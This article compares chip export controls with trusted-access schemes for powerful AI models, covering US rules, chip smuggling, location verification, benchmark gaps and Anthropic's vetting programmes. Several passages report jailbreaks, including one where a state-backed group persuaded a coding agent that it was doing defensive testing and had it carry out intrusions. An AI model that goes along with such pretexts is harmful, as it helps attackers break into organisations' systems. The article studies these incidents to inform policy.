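# Trusted-access frameworks for AI as an alternative to chip export controls

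## Two things a government can control: the chips or access to the models

A trusted-access framework is a set of rules that limits a powerful AI capability to people and companies that have passed a check. An export control on chips acts much earlier, by restricting the sale of the processors that companies need to build and run powerful models. The purpose of both is to keep hostile states and criminals from using AI for things such as breaking into computer systems or designing weapons. The two require officials to watch different things, because chips are physical goods that somebody has to ship, while a model is a file whose owner can sell access to anyone with an internet connection.

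The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to the National Law Review, whether an exporter needs a licence (the government's permission for a particular transfer) usually depends on what the item is and how the rules classify it, which country it is going to, who will receive it, and what they intend to do with it. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules cover everything inside the United States, goods of US origin wherever they are, and some foreign-made goods that contain US parts or are made with US technology. They can therefore bind a data centre in Malaysia that bought its servers from a dealer in a third country.

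### From the chip to the user

An AI model that can find and exploit software flaws, for example, is useful both to security staff repairing their systems and to intruders trying to break in. Before anyone can use such a model, a company has to obtain chips, train the model, store it and offer it as a service. A government can intervene at any of these steps.

An AI chip is a processor powerful enough to train or run large models, and developers link great numbers of them in data centres. The computing power they supply is usually called compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why governments chose compute as a point of control. For several years, models had improved fairly predictably as developers put more compute and data into pretraining, the first long stage in which a model learns from text, mostly from the internet. The chips for this were scarce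 and expensive, so regulators could tell who was in a position to build the next strong model from who had them. Caputo already thought in early 2025 that the link between having these chips and being able to build strong models was weakening, because companies were getting gains from models that "reason" at length while they answer.

However, generating long answers also uses compute, and US rules now account for this. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the agency's newest chip rule by what such computing power can both train and run, and lists cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption among the dangers. A country short of AI chips will struggle to train its own flaw-finding model, and it can run fewer copies of any model it obtains elsewhere. But the control is blunt. Chips that can train a hacking model can also train software that recommends products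 in an online shop, and BIS exempted commercial recommender systems from the rule.

A company can also use chips without owning them. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), "remote access" generally means renting the computing power of chips in someone else's data centre, with no hardware, software or technology passing to the customer. BIS had earlier advised that the EAR did not cover this service because the provider was not shipping anything. A Chinese company that could not buy the chips might still train its flaw-finding model on the same chips in another country, and the law on this was unsettled.

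The November 2026 rule addresses the problem with an end-use control, a licence requirement that depends on how an item will be used or who will use it, regardless of destination. Such controls predate the AI chip rules. According to BIS's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls*, for example, an exporter who knows that an item will be used to make chemical or biological weapons needs a licence, even for an ordinary item that would not otherwise require one. BIS can also notify a single company that a particular shipment or customer now requires a licence. This notice, which trade lawyers call an is-informed letter, takes effect without a published rule.

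Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which are stored in a set of files. According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, an adversary who obtained the weights could run the model without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes, or study it to build a rival. For example, someone who stole the weights of a flaw-finding model could retrain it so that it no longer refused to write attacks. A government can require developers to guard the files and to get a licence before sending them abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, would have required a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold no system had reached at the time, according to the law firm Steptoe (2025).

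Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The EAR exclude software and information that is already public, so a licence rule can do little to restrict these open-weight models. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model over the internet, which gives the developers several ways to control its use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the controls that the American AI company had placed on Fable 5, one of its most advanced models. They included safeguards against cyber misuse that many users found too broad, monitoring to detect and shut down attacks, and a rule that the company keeps customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the safeguards.

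Attempts to get around a model's safeguards, called jailbreaks, sometimes work, and Anthropic suspects that no provider can yet make a model that resists all of them. As a last resort, a provider can switch off a model it hosts, but nobody can switch off copies whose weights other people have already downloaded. Within about a day of a government order in June 2026, Anthropic had disabled the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer.

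A request to a model may not show what the user intends. Anthropic says that the jailbreak behind the June order consisted essentially of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it, and that defenders use the same level of capability every day. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the incident. Even so, attackers can exploit the same flaws that defenders want to fix, so a provider that wants to help defenders and refuse attackers has to know something about who is asking.

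Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are the standard way to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. Exporters have made similar checks for years, since many EAR requirements depend on what the exporter knows about the end use, the end user and the final destination, and BIS tells companies to look for "red flags" before they go ahead. The same duty is now spreading along the chip supply chain. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects a chip exporter under the November rule to keep records of the checks that a foreign data centre makes on its own customers, including checks on who owns them.

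Nationality matters as well as identity because, under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. Just Security applies the same reasoning to hosted models, concluding that if a model gives a user controlled technical information, the company that runs the model is most plausibly the exporter, whether or not it intended the model to have that ability.

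The problem is practical as well as legal. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading US developers with plain questions and no jailbreaks. Every model produced information, in at least one category of defence goods, that would probably fall under the State Department's separate export rules for arms. The testers did not build anything to check whether the information was right, so the test shows that models will give such answers but not how useful the answers are. When Just Security published the argument, neither Commerce nor State had issued authoritative guidance on the problem.

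### Who counts as trusted

Proposals for trusted access use one word for three different arrangements.

A trusted user is a person or organisation that gets access to a capability after vetting. The provider of a hosted model would normally do the vetting, and trusted users get answers that the safeguards withhold from the public. For instance, a firm that tests hospital networks for weaknesses might get help writing a working attack on one. A government can also decide who gets access, as in the June 2026 order, which based access on nationality alone.

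Under a trusted-developer framework, a government, or a certifier acting for it, would allow a company to build or release powerful models if it met stated safety and security conditions. For a flaw-finding model, these might include protecting the weights against theft and testing the safeguards before release. The European Union's AI Act partly does this. As Caputo describes it, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and it requires the provider to assess and reduce the risks and to report serious incidents. These duties depend on the scale of training, and a company does not earn a permit by meeting them. Anthropic has endorsed something closer to a permit system, in which the government could block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process.

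BIS can grant a cloud company or data-centre operator trusted status that lets it obtain AI chips on easier terms than other buyers in the same country. The Diffusion Rule had an elaborate version of this. According to Steptoe's summary, a cloud provider could qualify by following leading practices against the spread or theft of the technology. The November 2026 rule removed the authorisation scheme for data centres, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes, but the rule still favours some buyers. For example, companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt from a new licence requirement in five countries where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted.

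None of these statuses implies another. An operator that BIS trusts with chips could rent them to a developer that nobody has examined, and that developer could sell its model to users whose names it does not know.

### US policy since 2022

BIS began to restrict AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later to limit China's ability to obtain technology for modernising its military, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips, with tiers of countries, and added the control on model weights. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved licence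 applications for certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions in the text filed with the Federal Register include rigorous know-your-customer (KYC) checks by the recipient against unauthorised remote users. On 12 June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. A US official confirmed that the letter containing the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send AI chips to data centres anywhere in the world that supply large amounts of compute to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. It also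 formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where older rules use "Artificial Intelligence", because an executive order changed the official term.

### The positions

Supporters of chip controls want to deny adversaries the compute they need to train strong models or run them on a large scale. Supporters of user vetting want to limit the most dangerous capabilities to people whose identity and purpose have been checked. Advocates of certification would let a company build or release the strongest models only after it had shown that its safety and security were good enough. Others would keep selling AI chips abroad, but only to buyers who can show where the chips are and who uses them. Supporters of open access would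 leave strong models available to all, because they think researchers and defenders need them and determined adversaries will get similar tools anyway. Many people hold more than one of these positions, and governments combine them too. The Diffusion Rule, for example, put limits on chips, privileges for trusted buyers and a control on model weights into a single regulation.

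## The case for controlling chips

Supporters of chip controls point to the amount of hardware needed to train an advanced model. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. Epoch labels the figure speculative. Nvidia's H100 chip, which US rules restrict, can perform at most about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A developer who got 40 per cent of that speed in practice would need about 21,000 H100s for three months to do the same work. That many chips have to be manufactured, shipped, installed and supplied with electricity, and officials can try to count them at each stage.

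Few companies can make such chips. Nvidia is the largest supplier, and it depends on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to produce the H200, a chip closely related to the H100, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. A government with authority over a handful of firms can therefore control most of the world's supply. It has no comparable control over model weights, because anyone who has the files can copy them at almost no cost.

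Supporters also argue that refusing to sell chips does not require judging anyone's intentions. A licensing officer can refuse every buyer in China, whereas the provider of a model that finds security flaws has to guess whether a customer means to repair a network or break into it. The refusal also takes effect before there is a model to steal or misuse. TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips* (2025) quotes a strategic version of the argument from Nicholas Ganjei, a US attorney in Texas, in a statement on a smuggling case: "The country that controls these chips will control AI technology".

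### How the rules identify a chip

BIS decides which chips to restrict mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). To find a chip's TPP, one takes the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, and multiplies it by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a total counts as two operations. The speed has to be the "dense" one, which leaves out any gain from skipping zeros. For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers:

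TPP = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives nearly the same answer. Since October 2023, data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more have fallen under the strictest controls. Lower thresholds apply to chips with high performance for their area, because a buyer could otherwise replace one large processor with several small ones.

Fixed thresholds allow a manufacturer to design a chip that falls just below them. Nvidia designed the H20 for China this way, with a TPP of about 2,370, just under one of the lower thresholds at 2,400. China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by the time the Commerce Department began requiring licences for them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). TPP also doesn't account for memory, which matters a great deal for running models because the chip has to keep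 fetching the weights while it generates an answer. BIS's January 2026 policy for China therefore limits both, allowing case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, but Nvidia's newer B200 is too fast.

Whether an exporter needs a licence also depends on the destination. Sending H100s to China requires one, but in 2023 and 2024 an exporter could generally send them to Malaysia or Singapore without one.

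The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to goods made abroad with US technology, and advanced chip factories depend on American software and equipment. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan can therefore need an American licence before anyone ships it to China. Washington also restricts the sale of chipmaking machines, because a ban on finished chips would lose much of its force if Chinese factories could make equally good ones in the same numbers.

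### How many chips get through

Smuggling is the most obvious way for the controls to fail. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first method tracks chips diverted from the legitimate supply chain. It adds up the cases in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounts them for false or exaggerated allegations, and then scales up the total to account for undetected smuggling. The median assumption is that investigators and reporters detect a quarter of all smuggling. This method gives a median of about 530,000. The second method estimates sales on the black market inside China by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For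 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers. This method gives about 700,000.

The assumed detection rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI based it partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and says the evidence cannot settle whether the true rate is closer to 10 or 80 per cent. Roughly nine-tenths of the chips in its table of diversions also come from two cases: the Super Micro prosecution described below and the unproven case of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed.

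Other estimates are lower but compatible. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the number at 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' stated stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement among these estimates is less reassuring because they share inputs. The ChinaTalk estimate started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about dealers from CNAS.

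If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, but only about 3 per cent of the world's. That would give China roughly 9 per cent of the world total, excluding any chips its companies rented abroad. Critics can fairly say that a third of China's supply evaded the export controls, while supporters can answer that the whole supply, including smuggled chips, was small by world standards.

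Court records show how the smuggling works. The largest American case concerns servers from a manufacturer widely believed to be Super Micro Computer, a California company that has not been charged. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that the conspirators repackaged servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors also allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China in a few weeks in the spring of 2025. To deceive a Commerce Department inspector, the smugglers allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers and used a hair dryer to move the labels and serial-number stickers onto them.

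The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom the indictment calls a "fixer", pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate the export controls. A co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty and a sales manager is a fugitive, so most of the account remains untested in court.

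Other cases are similar but smaller. In October 2026 prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, with using false paperwork to send servers worth more than $300 million to China. The servers allegedly went first to Malaysia and Singapore, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. A month earlier, prosecutors in Taiwan had indicted nine people over exports of the newer B300 chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. The Texas case that prompted Ganjei's statement involved chips worth at least $160 million, some of which the smugglers had relabelled with the invented brand name "SANDKYAN". The sums in such announcements can exceed the value of what reached China. For the company at the centre of the Texas case, Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 H100s that the plea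 deal indicates arrived.

Much of this trade developed after the controls became stricter. Allen told the House science committee in *Written Testimony* that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, but that it was under way by early 2024. In mid-2024, reporters for The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks and received evidence from each of deals worth more than $100 million.

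### H200 sales and China's own chips

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, and a BIS policy set the terms in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity that went to American customers, that sales could not reduce the US supply, and that an independent US laboratory had to test the chips. Since TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, they had to pass through the United States on the way to China, which allowed the US government to collect a 25 per cent tariff.

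*Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* cites a CNAS estimate that the cap on H200 sales would allow about 900,000 chips, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for everything smuggled through 2025. The numbers are comparable because an H200 is as fast as an H100. If the purpose of the controls is to deny China computing power, this one licensing decision could have undermined them more than all that smuggling.

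Beijing then discouraged the purchases. In January, Chinese customs told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and officials warned technology companies not to buy them unless necessary, according to anonymous sources in TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026). Chinese companies had by then ordered more than two million H200s at around $27,000 each. Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval* reports that by May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten buyers, but Nvidia had not delivered any chips to them. It also reports that Trump said China "chose not to" approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips.

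Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper-generation data-centre products, which include the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them but did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Reuters reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Those 600,000 chips would be worth about $16 billion at the January price, almost seven times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter, which is a reason for some caution about the figure.

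China's refusal of American chips makes the controls harder to judge. During 2026 Washington was willing to allow the sale of hundreds of thousands of powerful chips to China, and it was largely Beijing that kept them out. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long argued that shutting American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors, and Beijing evidently wants domestic buyers to support companies such as Huawei. Still, the orders for two million H200s suggest that many Chinese companies preferred the American product when they could choose.

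China's domestic chip production is hard to measure, but Epoch AI's figures give a rough upper limit. The chips that China had bought legally or made itself by the end of 2025 came to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. H20s accounted for around 220,000 of these, which leaves at most about a million for Chinese production. The real number must be lower, because China had also legally imported other Nvidia chips before export rules covered them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* identifies two obstacles to increasing domestic production. The controls on chipmaking equipment make mass production more expensive, and the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented compared with Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for at least a few years, although they could train on domestic ones at a higher cost.

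### How far Chinese models are behind

If the controls hold China back, its models ought to trail American ones, and several groups measured the gap in 2026. The US government's testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, on nine benchmarks covering hacking, programming, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It treats the models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

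p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−δ))

CAISI rates models' ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that the Chinese model would solve half the time, the American model should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

CAISI later tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and reported separate results for general ability and hacking (CAISI, 2026). The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured only hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), using 70 short tasks and simulated company networks that a model had to break into step by step. Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, on an index that combines many benchmarks and on a separate index for hacking.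 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the hacking result.

| Evaluator | Models behind the frontier | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields combined | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | General index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
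| UK AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The size of the measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, and two of them were not public, so developers had less opportunity to prepare for them. As The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out, the gap widens over time in CAISI's report but holds fairly steady in an independent index from Artificial Analysis. UK AISI found that the gap in hacking was between 6 and 10 months through most of 2025 and has since narrowed.

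A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in capability. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never wrote an attack that let it run code of its choosing, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Yet it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so it can already break into some small, weakly defended networks.

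These measurements can't show what the chip controls achieved, because nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done without them. American companies might well have led anyway. Chinese developers have also narrowed the gap by means that have little to do with their own supply of chips. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, partly through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. If so, the lag understates how far the shortage of chips set China back. In late November, Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to nine months as Washington acted against distillation and tightened the export rules. If it does, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

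Epoch AI's gap is between open-weight and closed models, not between China and the United States. The best open models are now mostly Chinese, but American companies also publish some, and Chinese companies keep some of theirs closed. Comparing the best models also leaves out how many copies each side can run, which is where a shortage of chips might do the most harm.

Black-market prices are more direct evidence. Epoch AI says smuggled chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Buyers would not pay so much if they could get enough equivalent chips legally. The premium shows that the controls made computing power scarcer and more expensive for at least some Chinese companies, but it doesn't show how much they slowed the development of any model.

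### Checking where a chip is

The inspector in the Super Micro case had to rely on labels and serial numbers, which can be moved using a hair dryer. Location verification would instead rely on a secret that stays inside the chip. The manufacturer gives each chip its own private key, a long number used for signing messages, and keeps a matching public key that can check a signature but cannot produce one. Verification then takes four steps.

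1. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
3. The server uses the public key to check that the right chip signed the right number.
4. The server measures how long the reply took and works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so if the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most 150 × *t* kilometres away. If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. That rules out even Hainan, an island in southern China almost 2,000 kilometres away. Signals travel more slowly in optical fibre, and equipment along the way adds delay, so the chip is usually much closer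 than the limit.

Smugglers could not fake the reply by disguising the chip's internet address, as a VPN does, because the test measures how long the reply takes. If a computer in Singapore passed the question on to a chip in Shenzhen, the reply would arrive too late. Smugglers can add delay but not remove it, so they can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. To defeat the test, they would have to copy the private key out of the chip and put it on a computer near the server. Supporters say the key sits in protected hardware and each chip has a different one, so smugglers would have to break into thousands of chips one at a time. That argument holds only as long as nobody finds a flaw common to the whole design.

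Smugglers could also leave a chip unplugged or offline, so that the server gets no reply. Missing replies do not prove smuggling, because honest owners also switch chips off for repairs or moves, but they give inspectors a list of places to visit. This check would have exposed thousands of dummy servers immediately, because equipment that does not work cannot sign a reply.

A second objection is that foreign customers may fear that a chip that responds to an American server could also leak their data or let the US government switch it off, and they may prefer a supplier in another country. The test needs only a random number, a signature and a clock, and customers could ask independent engineers to confirm that the software does nothing else. It is less certain that this would satisfy a foreign government. A chip's location also does not identify its user, so a chip that stayed in Malaysia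 would pass every test even if a Chinese company were renting it.

The Chip Security Act would write some form of these checks into American law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, soon after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges. Accounts of its requirements differ. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* summarises a statement from supporters on the House select committee on China, who say that the Commerce Department would have to require location verification and that manufacturers would have to report credible information about diverted chips. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) describes the Foreign Affairs Committee's version as light regulation that does not force companies to build in tracking technology or a remote off-switch. It says that some existing business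 practices would count as security mechanisms and that the commerce secretary could waive some rules. The accounts may be compatible if a company can verify a location without new hardware, but a check of paperwork would be far weaker than a signed and timed reply.

By November the Chip Security Act was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence authorisation act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Senate's version also included the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the Match Act, which would press US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported on 4 December that, according to people familiar with the talks, House and Senate leaders had agreed to keep all three in the final text with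 minimal changes. The Chip Security Act was not yet law, because both chambers still had to pass the defence act and the president had to sign it, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

### Whether efficiency gains undo the controls

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. If a dangerous capability needs 20,000 chips this year and 2,000 a few years later, a government that wants to keep it from an adversary will have to track ever smaller shipments and restrict ever weaker chips.

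Epoch AI's data partly support this objection. It estimates that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of its estimate for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, more than five months after GPT-5, and scored 148 on Epoch AI's general index to GPT-5's 150, well within the margin of error. On the same assumptions as before, about 1,900 H100s could do that much training in three months, and the Texas smuggling case alone accounted for 1,776. The comparison overstates the Chinese developer's efficiency, since it leaves out failed experiments and any help from distillation. Even so, a control that lets hundreds of thousands of chips through cannot prevent a training run of that size.

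Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. To stop people from running such models, a government would have to restrict gaming graphics cards.

Supporters can reply that efficiency gains help everyone, so a company with ten times as many chips can apply the same method and train a stronger model. Better hardware also strengthens the controls, at least for a while. CNAS (2023) noted that AI chips' performance per dollar was doubling roughly every two years while the threshold for sales to China stayed fixed, so Chinese buyers would fall further behind what others could buy. But more chips cross the threshold as products improve, and CNAS expected their growing numbers to create more opportunities for smuggling.

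Chip controls can preserve a lead even as everyone becomes more efficient, because the lead depends on who has more computing power. They are much worse at permanently denying an adversary a particular capability, because the computing power it requires keeps falling. Finding and exploiting software flaws is already one such capability. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

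The controls have kept widening, but more efficient training was rarely the immediate reason. BIS restricted the H20 after Nvidia designed it to fit under the thresholds, and it extended the rules to rented computing power after Chinese companies found they could use chips abroad without importing them. Those changes closed loopholes and would probably have been necessary even if training had never become cheaper.

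A shortage of chips also limits how many copies of a model an adversary can run, but the cost of running them is falling too. UK AISI estimated that one long run in its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at its advertised price. The DeepSeek model got less far, but an attacker could make about seventy attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

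## The case for giving strong models only to vetted users

Supporters of vetting want the provider to give its strongest help only to people it has checked, because defenders and attackers can ask a model for the same thing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone who wants to patch the code or attack a system running it.

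Attackers have already exploited this ambiguity. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign that used its coding agent against about thirty organisations, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the operators persuaded the model that it was doing defensive security testing and left an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work to it. A few of the intrusions succeeded. An identity check might not have stopped the group, but the operators would also have had to invent a convincing company.

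Supporters also note that a provider keeps considerable control over a hosted model, whereas an exporter can do little about how a buyer uses a chip. The provider can monitor customers, cut them off, and change what each of them may do from day to day. It can also sell a model's results without giving anyone direct access to the model. Since August 2026, Anthropic's enterprise customers have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5, a model the company otherwise restricts. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), they get a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot ask the model for an attack. This is safer than direct access, although a list of unpatched flaws in widely used software would still help any attacker who obtained it.

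Vetting still works when a capability needs little computing power, which is an advantage over chip controls as training gets cheaper. But its usefulness is also temporary, because attackers can go elsewhere once another developer offers the same capability without checks. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, June 2026) predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Anthropic's restricted ones within 6 to 12 months. Vetting can therefore give defenders a head start, and its value depends on how much they fix in that time.

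### From GPT-2 to differential access

The idea of restricting access to AI models predates models that can hack. In 2019 OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2, an early text generator, to produce disinformation. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, the company released the model in stages and shared it with selected partners so that people had time to assess the effects of each release. By November 2019 anyone could download the full model.

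Toby Shevlane's paper *Structured Access* (2022) proposed a more lasting arrangement, in which developers would host their models instead of releasing the weights. The aim was to prevent dangerous uses while allowing safe ones.

Under differential access, a provider deliberately gives some users more access than others, whereas structured access can be offered to everybody on the same terms. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applies this idea to cybersecurity and proposes restrictions that tighten as a capability becomes more dangerous. Defenders would have priority even at the strictest level, so that they could prepare before attackers obtained similar capabilities.

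### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic put differential access into practice in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company decided against a general release and gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems or in open-source software.

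In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity program, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) mentions a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so a small hospital would have been very unlikely to qualify on that basis.

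Anthropic also ran a Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted security teams fewer restrictions on its less capable models. In October it merged the two schemes. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. The middle tier is for red teams, people who, with the owner's permission, attack a system to find its weaknesses.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
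|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Testing firms, in-house and government red teams | Organisations authorised to test critical systems |
| Work unlocked | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised simulated attacks, writing attack tools | Simulated attacks on systems such as power grids |
| Evidence | Identity and a description of the work | Also professional credentials or examples of past work | Also authority to test such systems, and work that Red Team Access blocks |
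| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

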